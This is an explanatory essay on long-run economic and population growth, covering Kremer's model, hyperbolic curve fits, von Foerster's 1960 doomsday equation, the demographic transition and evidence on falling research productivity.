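Kremer had anticipated some of this. He pointed out that random errors work against his result. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth, which is the opposite of what he predicted. He also did not think that the compilers had built acceleration into their guesses. If they had a theory, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

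That answers the worry about random noise, but a single bad figure at an important date can still badly distort the results. The *Atlas* puts world population in the year 1 at 170 million. With 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, population growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent a year after it. With the same starting figure but Durand's estimates of about 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500, growth instead fell from 0.043 percent a year to 0.035 percent.

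The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended accelerating growth in the comments on Garfinkel's post, conceded this point. He thought the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and that an error of that size would make it impossible to tell whether growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500.

Two accelerations in population growth are large enough to be visible despite errors of this size. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE and by a few hundredths of a percent afterwards. After 1500 the rate rose to several tenths of a percent and then, in the twentieth century, to above 1 percent. Almost nothing is known about how growth changed between these two accelerations.

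### How much do the modern figures matter?

R² measures how well a line explains differences in growth rates, and nearly all the large differences are recent. The four decades from 1950 to 1990 account for more than three fifths of the total variation in Kremer's data. However, those decades do not produce the whole result. The same unweighted regression on only the 33 periods before 1950 gives a slope of 0.54 and an R² of 0.92, almost exactly what Kremer found for the full set.

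With only the 24 periods up to 1700, the slope drops by about two-thirds, to 0.18, and the R² drops to 0.15. Population growth still tends to be faster when there are more people, but population size explains little of the variation in growth. Garfinkel ran a similar regression up to 1700 that estimated the exponent on population rather than assuming it, and found a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean that population size had no effect on its growth rate, so the pre-1700 figures do not rule that out. They do seem to rule out 1, the value in Kremer's basic model.

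The line also misses ancient growth by large multiples. For the 7 million people of 4000 BCE, a slope of 0.52 implies growth of about 0.004 percent a year, whereas the *Atlas* figures give 0.07 percent, nineteen times as much. This error barely lowers the R² because both numbers are tiny. Kremer argued that absolute errors are what matter in a regression, which is true of the arithmetic. But an error of this size is a serious failure if the question is whether the same relationship held for early farmers as for the Victorians.

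To answer the charge that his trend appears only after the industrial revolution, Kremer averaged population growth over very long periods. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Christiano also thought that comparing widely spaced dates was a better guide than a regression on many noisy periods. He reasoned that if population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes. But if it only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is believable. Both arguments depend on the doubtful population figure for the year 1.

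Garfinkel's more basic complaint was that the regression shows only that population growth has increased. If growth had sped up for some reason unrelated to population, such as better government, later populations would still be both larger and faster-growing, and the line would still slope upwards. In a comment on the post, David Roodman called this unfair, because Kremer had also checked whether the points scattered randomly around the line, as they should if the model is right. The result was mixed. In the main regression, several points in a row tend to fall above the line, then several below it, but Kremer could remove most of this pattern by allowing the relationship to change in 200 BCE and again in 1970.

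### One curve or a few jumps?

Garfinkel prefers an alternative in which growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years and then rose once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already worked out a version with several jumps, describing gross world product as the sum of a few economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy starts too small to notice in the total, but when it overtakes the rest, the whole economy appears to speed up.

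Hanson fitted two million years of output with a sum of four such terms, using De Long's figures and newer estimates for the period before farming. The average error was 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. In the fitted sum, output doubled every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. The fourth term doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. Hanson had no natural interpretation for this term, which seemed to be needed mainly because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a sum of three terms to fit.

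A sum of four exponentials, one for each growing economy, has eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. With so many more adjustable numbers, the sum was bound to fit better. Christiano made this objection and added that a sum of three exponentials fits very badly for the period since 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answered that there is no reason to expect a transition lasting several centuries to follow a sum of exponentials closely. He also pointed to a one-off boost in the same period, when maize and potatoes were brought from the Americas and fed more people in the Old World.

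Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried to give the single curve a fairer test by letting chance play a part in it. His equation is roughly

growth of GWP = s · GWP^B + δ + random shocks

where s sets the overall pace and δ is a small steady loss, as when people forget skills or tools wear out. B determines how strongly growth responds to size. At zero, size makes no difference, and at 1 the first term is proportional to size, as in Kremer's basic model. Any B above zero makes growth accelerate.

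The shocks correct a flaw in Kremer's method, which treats the error in each period as if it had no effect on later periods. But in the model, a plague that kills a third of the population also leaves fewer inventors for the next century. When Roodman tried both methods on thousands of simulated histories, the estimates from Kremer's varied nearly three times as widely.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the economy would then raise the first term by about 46 percent, whereas Kremer's rule would double it. Roodman's estimate for population alone was about half of Kremer's. Roodman also re-estimated B after shifting the whole GWP series down, and then up, by its margin of error. The downward shift cut the oldest figures by almost two thirds and the upward shift nearly tripled them, but B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is good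 evidence that general uncertainty about the distant past does not produce the result. It does not test for a mistake at one date, such as the year 1, because every figure moved in the same direction.

The fitted curve explodes, reaching infinity at a finite date. Starting from the economy of 2019, half of the simulated futures do so by 2047. With population in place of GWP, the median date is 2175. Roodman took this as a sign that the equation omits something that must start to matter before then, such as limited natural resources, rather than as a literal prediction. When he changed a related model so that production used up a resource, the economy collapsed as it approached the explosion. A curve can describe the past well and still fail later, so the absurd date alone is no reason to reject the fit before 1950.

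The curve's consecutive misses in the nineteenth century and in recent decades matter more. Roodman granted in his reply to Garfinkel that growth may have accelerated in episodes. *Additive Growth*, by the economist Thomas Philippon, also finds breaks, but in a different pattern. Philippon argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and that this amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

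Whether growth came in jumps or followed a smooth curve is only limited evidence about whether population drove it. Hanson suggested that each new way of growing might become possible only once the economy is large enough, or that a larger economy is more likely to stumble on one. Population would then have helped to cause the jumps. A smooth curve could come from anything that builds on itself, including capital or schooling. Roodman's equation has only one variable, total output, so even a perfect fit would not show that people mattered more than their tools.

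### Checking each half of the loop

Since curves cannot identify the cause, it helps to look at the two links in the loop separately: whether better ideas led to more people, and whether more people led to better ideas.

The first link, from technology to population, has good support. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Technology and population may each cause the other, so simply comparing them would not have shown how technology affected population. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the date when a region took up farming as a stand-in for its later technology, and predicted that date from the number of wild species suitable for farming that lived nearby before farming began. Later populations could not have affected that number.

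Places with better technology or more fertile land had denser populations in all three years, but the effect on income per person was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect on income was about a tenth as large as the effect on density. Improvements in technology between 1000 BCE and 1 CE were likewise followed by denser populations over the next thousand years, but not by noticeably higher incomes. The income data could be too poor to show a modest effect, since estimates for the year 1 are rough at best. Still, the results match what Malthus's theory predicts, which Kremer had assumed without testing.

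The second link is harder to test because hardly anyone has measured productivity over the relevant centuries, except in England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series over that long a period. In the Malthusian model, wages, like income per person, are proportional to A / p^(1−α), where A now stands for productivity. If population falls and wages rise only as much as the extra land per worker explains, A has not changed. If wages are higher than the model predicts from population, A has risen.

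The method relies on plagues, which halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. Wages rose as the population fell, then fell as it recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that productivity had not grown. After that, wages and population rose together. The paper's full estimates put productivity growth at zero from 1250 to about 1600, then 2 percent a decade until 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

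Flat productivity in England for 350 years is less of a problem for a theory of constant acceleration than it seems. World population grew by about 0.055 percent a year between 1200 and 1500. With land's exponent at one third, Kremer's model then implies productivity growth of roughly 0.2 percent a decade, which is too slow to detect in English wages. Bouscasse and colleagues confirm that a rate this slow is consistent with their estimates.

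The change after 1600 is harder to explain by population. World population was 28 percent larger in 1600 than in 1500, according to the *Atlas* figures. In Kremer's basic model, productivity growth should therefore have been about 28 percent faster, rising from 0.2 percent a decade to perhaps 0.3. English productivity growth rose from nothing measurable to 2 percent a decade, when England had about as many people as it had three centuries earlier. England could use ideas from elsewhere, however, and the estimates are open to dispute. An older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But if the newer estimates are roughly right, something other than the number of people set off the change.

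Bouscasse and colleagues list the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and growing foreign trade as possible causes of England's early growth. By their dating, growth was already under way in the first decades of the 1600s. A popular explanation credits the Civil War, which began in 1642, and the Glorious Revolution, which limited the king's power in 1688, but both came too late to have started it. Some of the causes they list fit easily into a theory based on ideas. Printing, for instance, lets each discovery reach more people and gives each inventor more to build on.

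The English data also show that the loop was slow. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss. A good idea in 1600 would therefore have added very few inventors by 1650. At that speed, the loop could work over thousands of years, but it doesn't explain sudden changes well.

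### Were inventors better paid?

People need a reason to look for ideas as well as the ability to find them. Jones therefore included in his 1999 model of growth since 25,000 BCE the share of total output that goes to inventors, through patents, prizes, patrons or any other route. In the model, the share of workers who look for ideas equals this share of output. The output share represents institutions in a broad sense, because a patent is worth little where a ruler can seize the profits.

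He estimates that the world produced 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as it did between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. That number is the product of three factors. Having more people multiplied the output of ideas by 108, after an allowance for duplicated effort, and better rewards multiplied it by 245. Earlier discoveries made research easier, but this contributed a factor of only 4. For 1500 to 1900, by contrast, population and rewards contributed almost equally, with factors of about 38 and 39.

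Jones chose the figures for rewards himself, because no one knows what share of output went to inventors in, for example, ancient Egypt. He set the share at 5 percent for the twentieth century and then chose its value in each earlier period so that the model would reproduce the population data exactly. "Property rights" therefore includes everything that population and past discoveries cannot explain, along with any errors in the ancient figures. In some periods an exact fit required negative rewards, so Jones set them to zero and assumed that productivity had temporarily dropped, by almost a third in the time of the Black Death.

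Jones also ran the model with rewards fixed at half a percent of output. It still produced thousands of years of very slow growth followed by a sharp rise, though the simulated population was too large along the way. In another run, he let rewards change until the nineteenth century and then held them constant, and the industrial revolution came more than 300 years late. In this model, the feedback between population and ideas makes an industrial revolution inevitable at some point, but institutions largely determine when it happens.

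The two causes also strengthen each other, since better rewards lead to many more ideas in a population of a billion than in one of a million. Assigning each cause a fixed percentage of the credit is therefore somewhat artificial.

### How much of the acceleration was due to population?

Population almost certainly contributed to growth before 1950. The comparison between countries shows that better technology supported more people, and the isolated regions and the world data both suggest that technology improved faster when there were more people to improve it. None of these results would be conclusive alone. The nonrivalry of ideas is also a good reason to expect this effect.

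The strength of the effect is much less certain. Doubling the population would double its growth rate under Kremer's rule and raise it by about half on Roodman's estimates. For the years before 1700, Garfinkel's estimates range from a small decrease to an increase of about 40 percent. The effect seems most likely to be well below Kremer's estimate, because his depends heavily on the centuries after 1700, when schooling, trade and science were also changing.

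Between the first two centuries CE and the early twentieth century, world population growth became about fifteen times faster, while the population itself grew nearly tenfold. If growth rises in proportion to population, the larger population accounts for most of the acceleration. If growth rises with roughly the square root of population, as in Roodman's fit, the larger population accounts for slightly more than a threefold increase, leaving a factor of four or five to other causes. Jones's roughly equal split between population and rewards for the period before 1900 is broadly in line with this lower estimate.

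A growing population is the best-supported single cause of faster economic growth over the ten thousand years from the first farms to 1900, but the evidence does not show that it mattered more than all other causes combined. It was probably not the main reason productivity took off in England when it did, because the population had changed far too little by 1600.

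## Why did growth stop accelerating around 1960?

The best-known description of the long acceleration appeared in *Science* in November 1960, shortly before the acceleration ended. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

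population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is almost 1, so population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. It doubles each time half of the remaining years pass, and it becomes infinite when none are left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on this curve population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 percent.

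The three engineers reasoned that most animals compete harder for food and space as their numbers rise, which slows population growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. As Kremer points out, they did not build an economic model to explain how.

They did not expect an infinite population either. The estimated date had a margin of error of five and a half years each way. Von Foerster looked for a convenient Friday the 13th near the middle of that range, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The 13th of November was also his birthday. The paper's serious proposal was to hold population steady by halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

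As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science*, called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted by Slashdot). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objected that this misses the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that extrapolating a fixed model was hopeless and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's resources did.

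In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but von Foerster's paper advocated smaller families and discussed ways to bring them about, such as heavy taxes on couples with more than two children. The world's birth rate has since fallen to about half its 1960 level.

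### When did population leave the curve?

The table compares the 1960 equation with what happened. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's data.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth over the next decade on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
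| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 (to 2022) |
| Nov. 2022 | 45 | 8.0 | – | – |

In the 1950s and 1960s population grew faster than the equation predicted. Growth fell below the predicted rate only during the 1970s, and population stayed above the forecast for another twenty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says it dropped below the forecast around 1993. The forecast had lasted three decades, although in 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

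Kremer's regression line leads to almost the same doomsday. With its slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people, and 2.516 billion people in 1950, the time left until infinity is

1 / (0.00524 × 2.516) ≈ 76 years

which also ends in 2026. The agreement is not independent confirmation, since both fits rely on much the same history. For mid-2026, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people. Kremer's line implies that a population of that size should grow by 4.3 percent a year. The UN puts the actual rate at 0.83 percent.

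### Why did couples have fewer children?

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates, and later in birth rates, that happens as countries grow richer. Before it starts, women have many children but many of the children die, so population hardly grows. Then better food, sanitation and medicine cut deaths while births stay high, and population grows rapidly until births fall too. World population growth peaked in 1963 because the gap between birth and death rates was widest then. Death rates in poorer countries had dropped quickly, and most of the fall in births was still to come.

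Economists have offered several reasons for the fall in births, and more than one of them could be right.

**The value of parents' time.** Raising a child takes time, which costs more when wages are higher. But higher wages also help parents afford children, so a general rise in pay need not reduce births. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil, whose 1992 theory Kremer cites, therefore looked at women's pay relative to men's. If a man earns 100, his wife earns 50, and each child takes up a fifth of her working time, a child costs the couple 10 in lost pay, or 6.7 percent of their joint income. That share stays the same if both wages double. If only hers doubles, a child costs 20 out of 200, or 10 percent.

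When good jobs require schooling, parents may prefer educating two children well to raising six with little schooling. Each child then costs more because the parents choose to spend more on it. Children at school also earn less for the family than children working on a farm, and parents with savings or pensions depend less on their children in old age.

Lower child mortality reduces the number of births couples need. If a third of children die young, a couple needs three births on average to end up with two adult children, but only two if nearly all survive. Parents may take a generation to trust that their children will live, and in the meantime families are unusually large.

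Lower mortality can explain why births fell, but not why parents with several times their grandparents' income did not raise more surviving children, as people in a Malthusian economy would have. Children must have become more expensive relative to income, or parents must have come to want other things more. Either change breaks the loop between population and ideas, because extra output no longer leads to extra people.

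Income alone does not determine when births decline. A study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), finds that recent declines are increasingly concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated people. Poorer countries did not have to become as rich as the rich countries before following them toward smaller families.

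### How Kremer's model produces the transition

Kremer's fuller model replaces the instant response of population to income with a more realistic one. When income is very low, population shrinks. As income rises, population growth increases to a maximum at an income Kremer calls y*, then falls.

The economy then reaches the transition on its own. As before, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in methods supports 3 percent more people.

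1. When ideas improve methods by 0.1 percent a year, population has to grow by 0.3 percent a year to use up the gain. An income slightly above subsistence is enough to produce that growth.
2. A larger population finds ideas faster. When methods improve by 0.5 percent a year, population has to grow by 1.5 percent, and people will only multiply that fast if their income is higher. Income therefore creeps upwards.
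3. Suppose population can never grow faster than 2.3 percent a year, the peak rate of 1963. Once methods improve by more than about 0.8 percent a year, no level of income can produce enough people to use up the gain. Income keeps rising and passes y*.
4. Births now fall. Crowding cancels less of each improvement, so income rises faster still.

Kremer's model correctly shows world income per person rising well before population growth peaked. But it does not explain why births fall at high incomes, because Kremer assumed that they do, based on earlier theories and surveys. If population growth had merely levelled off at its maximum, technology would still have grown faster than population and incomes would still have risen, but birth rates would not have fallen.

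Kremer's model did not predict the slowdown. In the model, ideas depend on how many people are alive, and that number keeps rising after its growth rate has peaked. Kremer therefore expected technology and income per person to keep accelerating for some time after the peak. Instead, the growth rate of world output per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### What slower population growth did to world output

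Slower population growth can reduce the growth of gross world product (GWP) because it adds fewer people to produce and consume, and eventually leaves fewer people to look for ideas.

First, slower population growth directly lowers GWP growth. Population growth has fallen from 2.3 percent in 1963 to about 0.8 percent, which takes 1.5 percentage points off GWP growth if output per person grows as fast as before. An economy that grew by 5.3 percent a year with 1963's population growth would now grow by 3.8 percent, even if living standards kept rising at the same rate.

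Slower population growth accounts for slightly more than half of the decline in GWP growth since the 1960s. In that decade, GWP grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year and population by 2.0 percent. The United Nations estimates that GWP grew by 3.0 percent in 2025, as Zawya reports. GWP growth has therefore fallen by 2.2 points, and population growth by 1.2. This comparison is rough, because the UN and De Long weight countries differently. Population accounted for less than a fifth of the fall between the 1960s and the 1980s, but most of the fall since then.

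Even this "immediate" effect is delayed, because a baby who was not born in 1964 would have produced nothing until about 1980. Until then, one fewer birth meant that about the same total output was divided among fewer people, so output per person rose. Total output may even have risen if the mother took a job. Lower birth rates therefore cannot have caused much of the fall in GWP growth during the 1970s by either route.

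The effect on ideas comes even later, in the late 1980s if researchers start work at about 25. The United States and several other rich countries had a baby boom after the Second World War, so their number of young adults was growing quickly in the 1970s, just as productivity growth fell.

According to the table of the 1960 forecast, the world had more people during the 1960s and 1970s than the accelerating curve required, and population did not fall short of the curve until the 1990s. A shortage of people relative to that curve therefore cannot explain why GWP growth peaked in the 1960s and 1970s.

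World totals may be misleading, however, because most of the extra people lived in countries that did little research. In the countries at the frontier, birth rates began to fall in the nineteenth century. From then on, higher incomes there no longer made the number of potential inventors grow faster, and a few decades later growth in output per person levelled off at about 2 percent a year. The theory of ideas predicts that growth will level off when this feedback from income to population ends, and the timing is about right.

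Rising population growth and catch-up kept world growth accelerating for another half-century, but both were temporary. A country can bring its child mortality close to zero only once, and catch-up slows as the gap narrows. On this reading, these boosts began to fade in the 1960s, and the feedback between output and inventors had already weakened at the frontier two or three generations earlier.

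This account is plausible, but it does not explain why productivity growth at the frontier dropped after 1973, or why frontier growth stayed so close to 2 percent for a century while population growth there varied a good deal.

### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

In 2019 Scott Alexander published a post on his blog Slate Star Codex titled *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. A singularity here is the date at which a growth curve reaches infinity. Alexander argued that population growth had, since ancient times, kept the world economy on course to reach one in the early twenty-first century, until the demographic transition stopped it.

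Alexander is right that hyperbolic growth needs some way of turning output into more inventors, and that falling birth rates removed the only one the world had. Alexander also noticed that growth in the advanced countries, where most new technology came from, had stopped accelerating earlier than in the world as a whole, and suggested that this happened in Britain around 1900.

The essay's details are weaker. It dates population's departure from its hyperbolic path to 1961, but the growth rate was still rising then, and population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve for three more decades. It also credits von Foerster with Kremer's model, in which each person may make a discovery that improves the economy. Von Foerster's 1960 paper relied on cooperation in general and had no equation for technology.

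A larger problem is the claim that a Roman or a medieval Burgundian with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated only that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with newer population estimates and found two separate accelerations. From 1700 to 2000, population followed a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 forecast. Before 1700, it followed a much slower one that reaches infinity in 3130. Someone fitting the same type of curve to those estimates in 1700 would have put the singularity more than a thousand years away.

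Biology would have stopped population growth from accelerating in any case. Demographers objected in the 1960s that population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The real limit on the growth rate is much lower. If a generation lasts 25 years and every couple raises four surviving children, population doubles each generation, growing by 2.8 percent a year. Population on Kremer's curve would have had to grow that fast by about 1990. If every couple raises six, population triples each generation and grows by 4.4 percent a year, which the curve would have required by about 2003. Larger families are possible, but each further increase in family size would keep population on the curve for only a few more years.

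Without the demographic transition, population growth would still have stopped accelerating, probably within a few decades of 1990. It would have continued at a high constant rate until land or food ran short, and in semi-endogenous theory economic growth would have settled at a constant rate too. The fall in births prevented some further decades of acceleration and left growth slower afterwards than it would otherwise have been. Even without that fall, there would have been no singularity in 2026, because no human population could have produced one.

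This ceiling applies to people, but the loop can run on anything that can do research. Alexander notes that industrial societies built tractors to make up for missing workers, but tractors cannot invent things. If AI systems could, money would again buy more researchers, without a 25-year wait for them to grow up. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay commented that AI was likely to help human researchers long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough to restore hyperbolic growth. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second may add very little, so the number of scientists would still limit the number of discoveries.

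## Did the number of researchers fall, or did each one achieve less?

The number of researchers did not fall. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that US research effort was 23 times as large in the 2000s as in the 1930s, a rise of 4.3 percent a year. Yet TFP grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. A lack of researchers could have slowed growth only if their number rose too slowly to make up for the decline in what each one added.

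### Counting researchers

Official statistics count researchers in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Jones used counts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to compare growth before and after 2003, roughly when US productivity growth weakened again. The last column of the table follows from the two growth rates.

| Researchers in | Growth to 2003 (% a year) | Growth 2003–2018 (% a year) | Total rise |
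|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1981 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.9-fold |
| OECD countries, from 1981 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.7-fold |
| OECD, China and Russia, from 1991 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3-fold |

All three rows show more researchers in 2018 than in 2003, but the growth rate fell by 38 percent in the United States and by about a third in the OECD. Most of the slowdown disappears when China and Russia are added.

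Which row to use depends on how much Chinese research produces ideas that are new to the world. An engineer in Shenzhen who works out how to build a machine that a German firm already sells raises productivity in China but adds no new idea. Jones could not say how much Chinese research was of this kind, so he relied mainly on the US and OECD figures. The right figure probably lies between the second and third rows, and moves closer to the third as Chinese firms catch up.

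The third row also makes growth look steadier than it was, partly because the number of Russian researchers shrank in the 1990s, which held down the combined growth rate before 2003. Chinese gains then raised the rate in the second period.

All of these counts miss people. As Jones points out, someone who starts a firm to try out a new product is looking for a new idea, but research statistics usually omit such people, as well as mechanics who improve machines on the shop floor. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to the firms that own them, which gives some idea of how much is missed. Firms that reported research spending in official surveys received 65 percent of patents in the late 1970s and 59 percent in the 2010s. Most of the other patents went to firms for which the surveys had recorded no research, whether or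 not they did any.

A constant undercount would leave the growth rates correct, but if the statistics cover a larger share of research than they used to, some of the measured increase is only better recording. This has surely happened since the 1930s, as companies moved tinkering out of the workshop and into research departments. But only an enormous change in recording could account for a 23-fold rise. If the statistics had included only a tenth of research in the 1930s and all of it in the 2000s, research effort would still have more than doubled. There would have been no increase only if they had missed 96 percent of it in the 1930s.

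The slowdown after 2003 is smaller, so errors could more easily account for it. If research had been moving into places the surveys don't cover, the official count would show a slowdown that never happened. There is no sign of this in the patent figures, though. The share of patents going to firms with recorded research spending fell between the 1980s and the 1990s but has stayed at 59 percent since.

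Head counts also treat all researchers as equally able. If firms hire the most gifted people first, each new recruit adds less than the last, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. Ekerdt and Wu show in a 2024 paper, cited by Fort and colleagues, that this can happen while the share of workers in research is rising, but the decline is temporary. But new recruits need not be less gifted, because research has long drawn on a narrow group. Women were less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016, according to patent data that Jones cites.

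### What each researcher adds to growth

Bloom and colleagues partly accounted for differences in ability by measuring spending instead of counting people. They divided US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gave the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $1 million when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 20 researchers. If it spends $2 million after graduate pay has doubled, it still counts as 20. Someone less able, who earns less than the average graduate, counts as less than one researcher.

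Using average graduate pay may exaggerate the growth in effective researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and average pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of people with a given ability. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate pay, and the results were similar.

They then divided TFP growth by the number of effective researchers and called the result research productivity. It is constant in Romer's model, but in the US data it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the 23-fold rise in the number of effective researchers, since TFP growth itself fell by less than half.

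On these figures, research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, nearly fivefold again by the 1980s, and then only 1.7-fold by the 2000s.

Because TFP depends on much more than research, Bloom and colleagues also looked for narrower cases in which they could measure progress more directly.

The best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law, which is growth of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 of their equipment suppliers, and found that the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate over that period. They would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014 if each researcher had been as productive as one in 1971.

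The main risk in this calculation is leaving out firms that mattered in 1971 but have since faded, which would make the rise in research look too large. Counting only Intel, which accounted for just 0.4 percent of chip research in 1971, would give a rise of almost 350-fold. Bloom and colleagues therefore included early leaders such as Fairchild. Their estimates of the increase ranged from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly they defined chip research.

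Crops show the same pattern with more variation. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better seed rose 23-fold for corn and sixfold for wheat. If research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is included, the increases were about fivefold and twofold. Research productivity fell for all four crops if only seed research is counted. If crop protection is included, it fell for corn, soybeans and wheat but rose by 1.3 percent a year for cotton.

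For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. That number has shown little trend since 1970, while the industry's research effort has risen ninefold. Approvals per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by better cancer survival with the number of published clinical trials, its measure of research effort. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each trial published. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But it had risen in the decade before 1985, so a field's research productivity can rise for a while before it falls.

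The evidence from companies is weaker. Among publicly listed US firms, sales growth per effective researcher fell by about 11 percent a year across three decades. But sales can rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to research. Large, old firms also tend to grow more slowly than small, young ones, so a company's research would seem to get less productive as the company aged, even if new ideas were no harder to find.

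The economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found research productivity falling there too, as the blog Nintil notes.

### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

These results give estimates of β, the exponent that measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, so that researchers do not duplicate each other's work, then

β = (rate at which research productivity falls) / (growth rate of A)

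In the US economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year, so β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4. The crop figures in the table count only research on seed.

| Case | Fall in research productivity (% a year) | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Listed firms, four measures of growth | 4.5–14.5 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Cotton | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Whole US economy | 5.1 | 3.4 |
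| Soybeans | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Corn | 9.9 | 7.2 |

Jones's figure of about 3 for the whole economy comes from the version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues published in 2020. If λ is 3/4 instead of 1, the estimate of 3.4 drops to about 2.7.

Chips have the lowest β in the table, yet their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. A β of 0.2 means that each 1 percent improvement in chip density makes the next one only 0.2 percent harder, but chip makers made so many improvements that these small increases added up. In the whole economy, each 1 percent improvement makes the next one about 3 percent harder, but there have been far fewer of them. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip makers kept expanding their research because better chips are useful almost everywhere, so the gains were worth the rising cost.

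All of this assumes that the right test is whether a researcher can keep producing the same percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions this benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. If productivity naturally rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon argues, then β would be 1, and a constant number of researchers would produce a falling percentage growth rate without anyone becoming less effective.

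For chips, the answer depends on whether a researcher's output is measured in transistors added or in percentage growth. Density rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a chip researcher in 2014 was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971, although the percentage gain per researcher had fallen.

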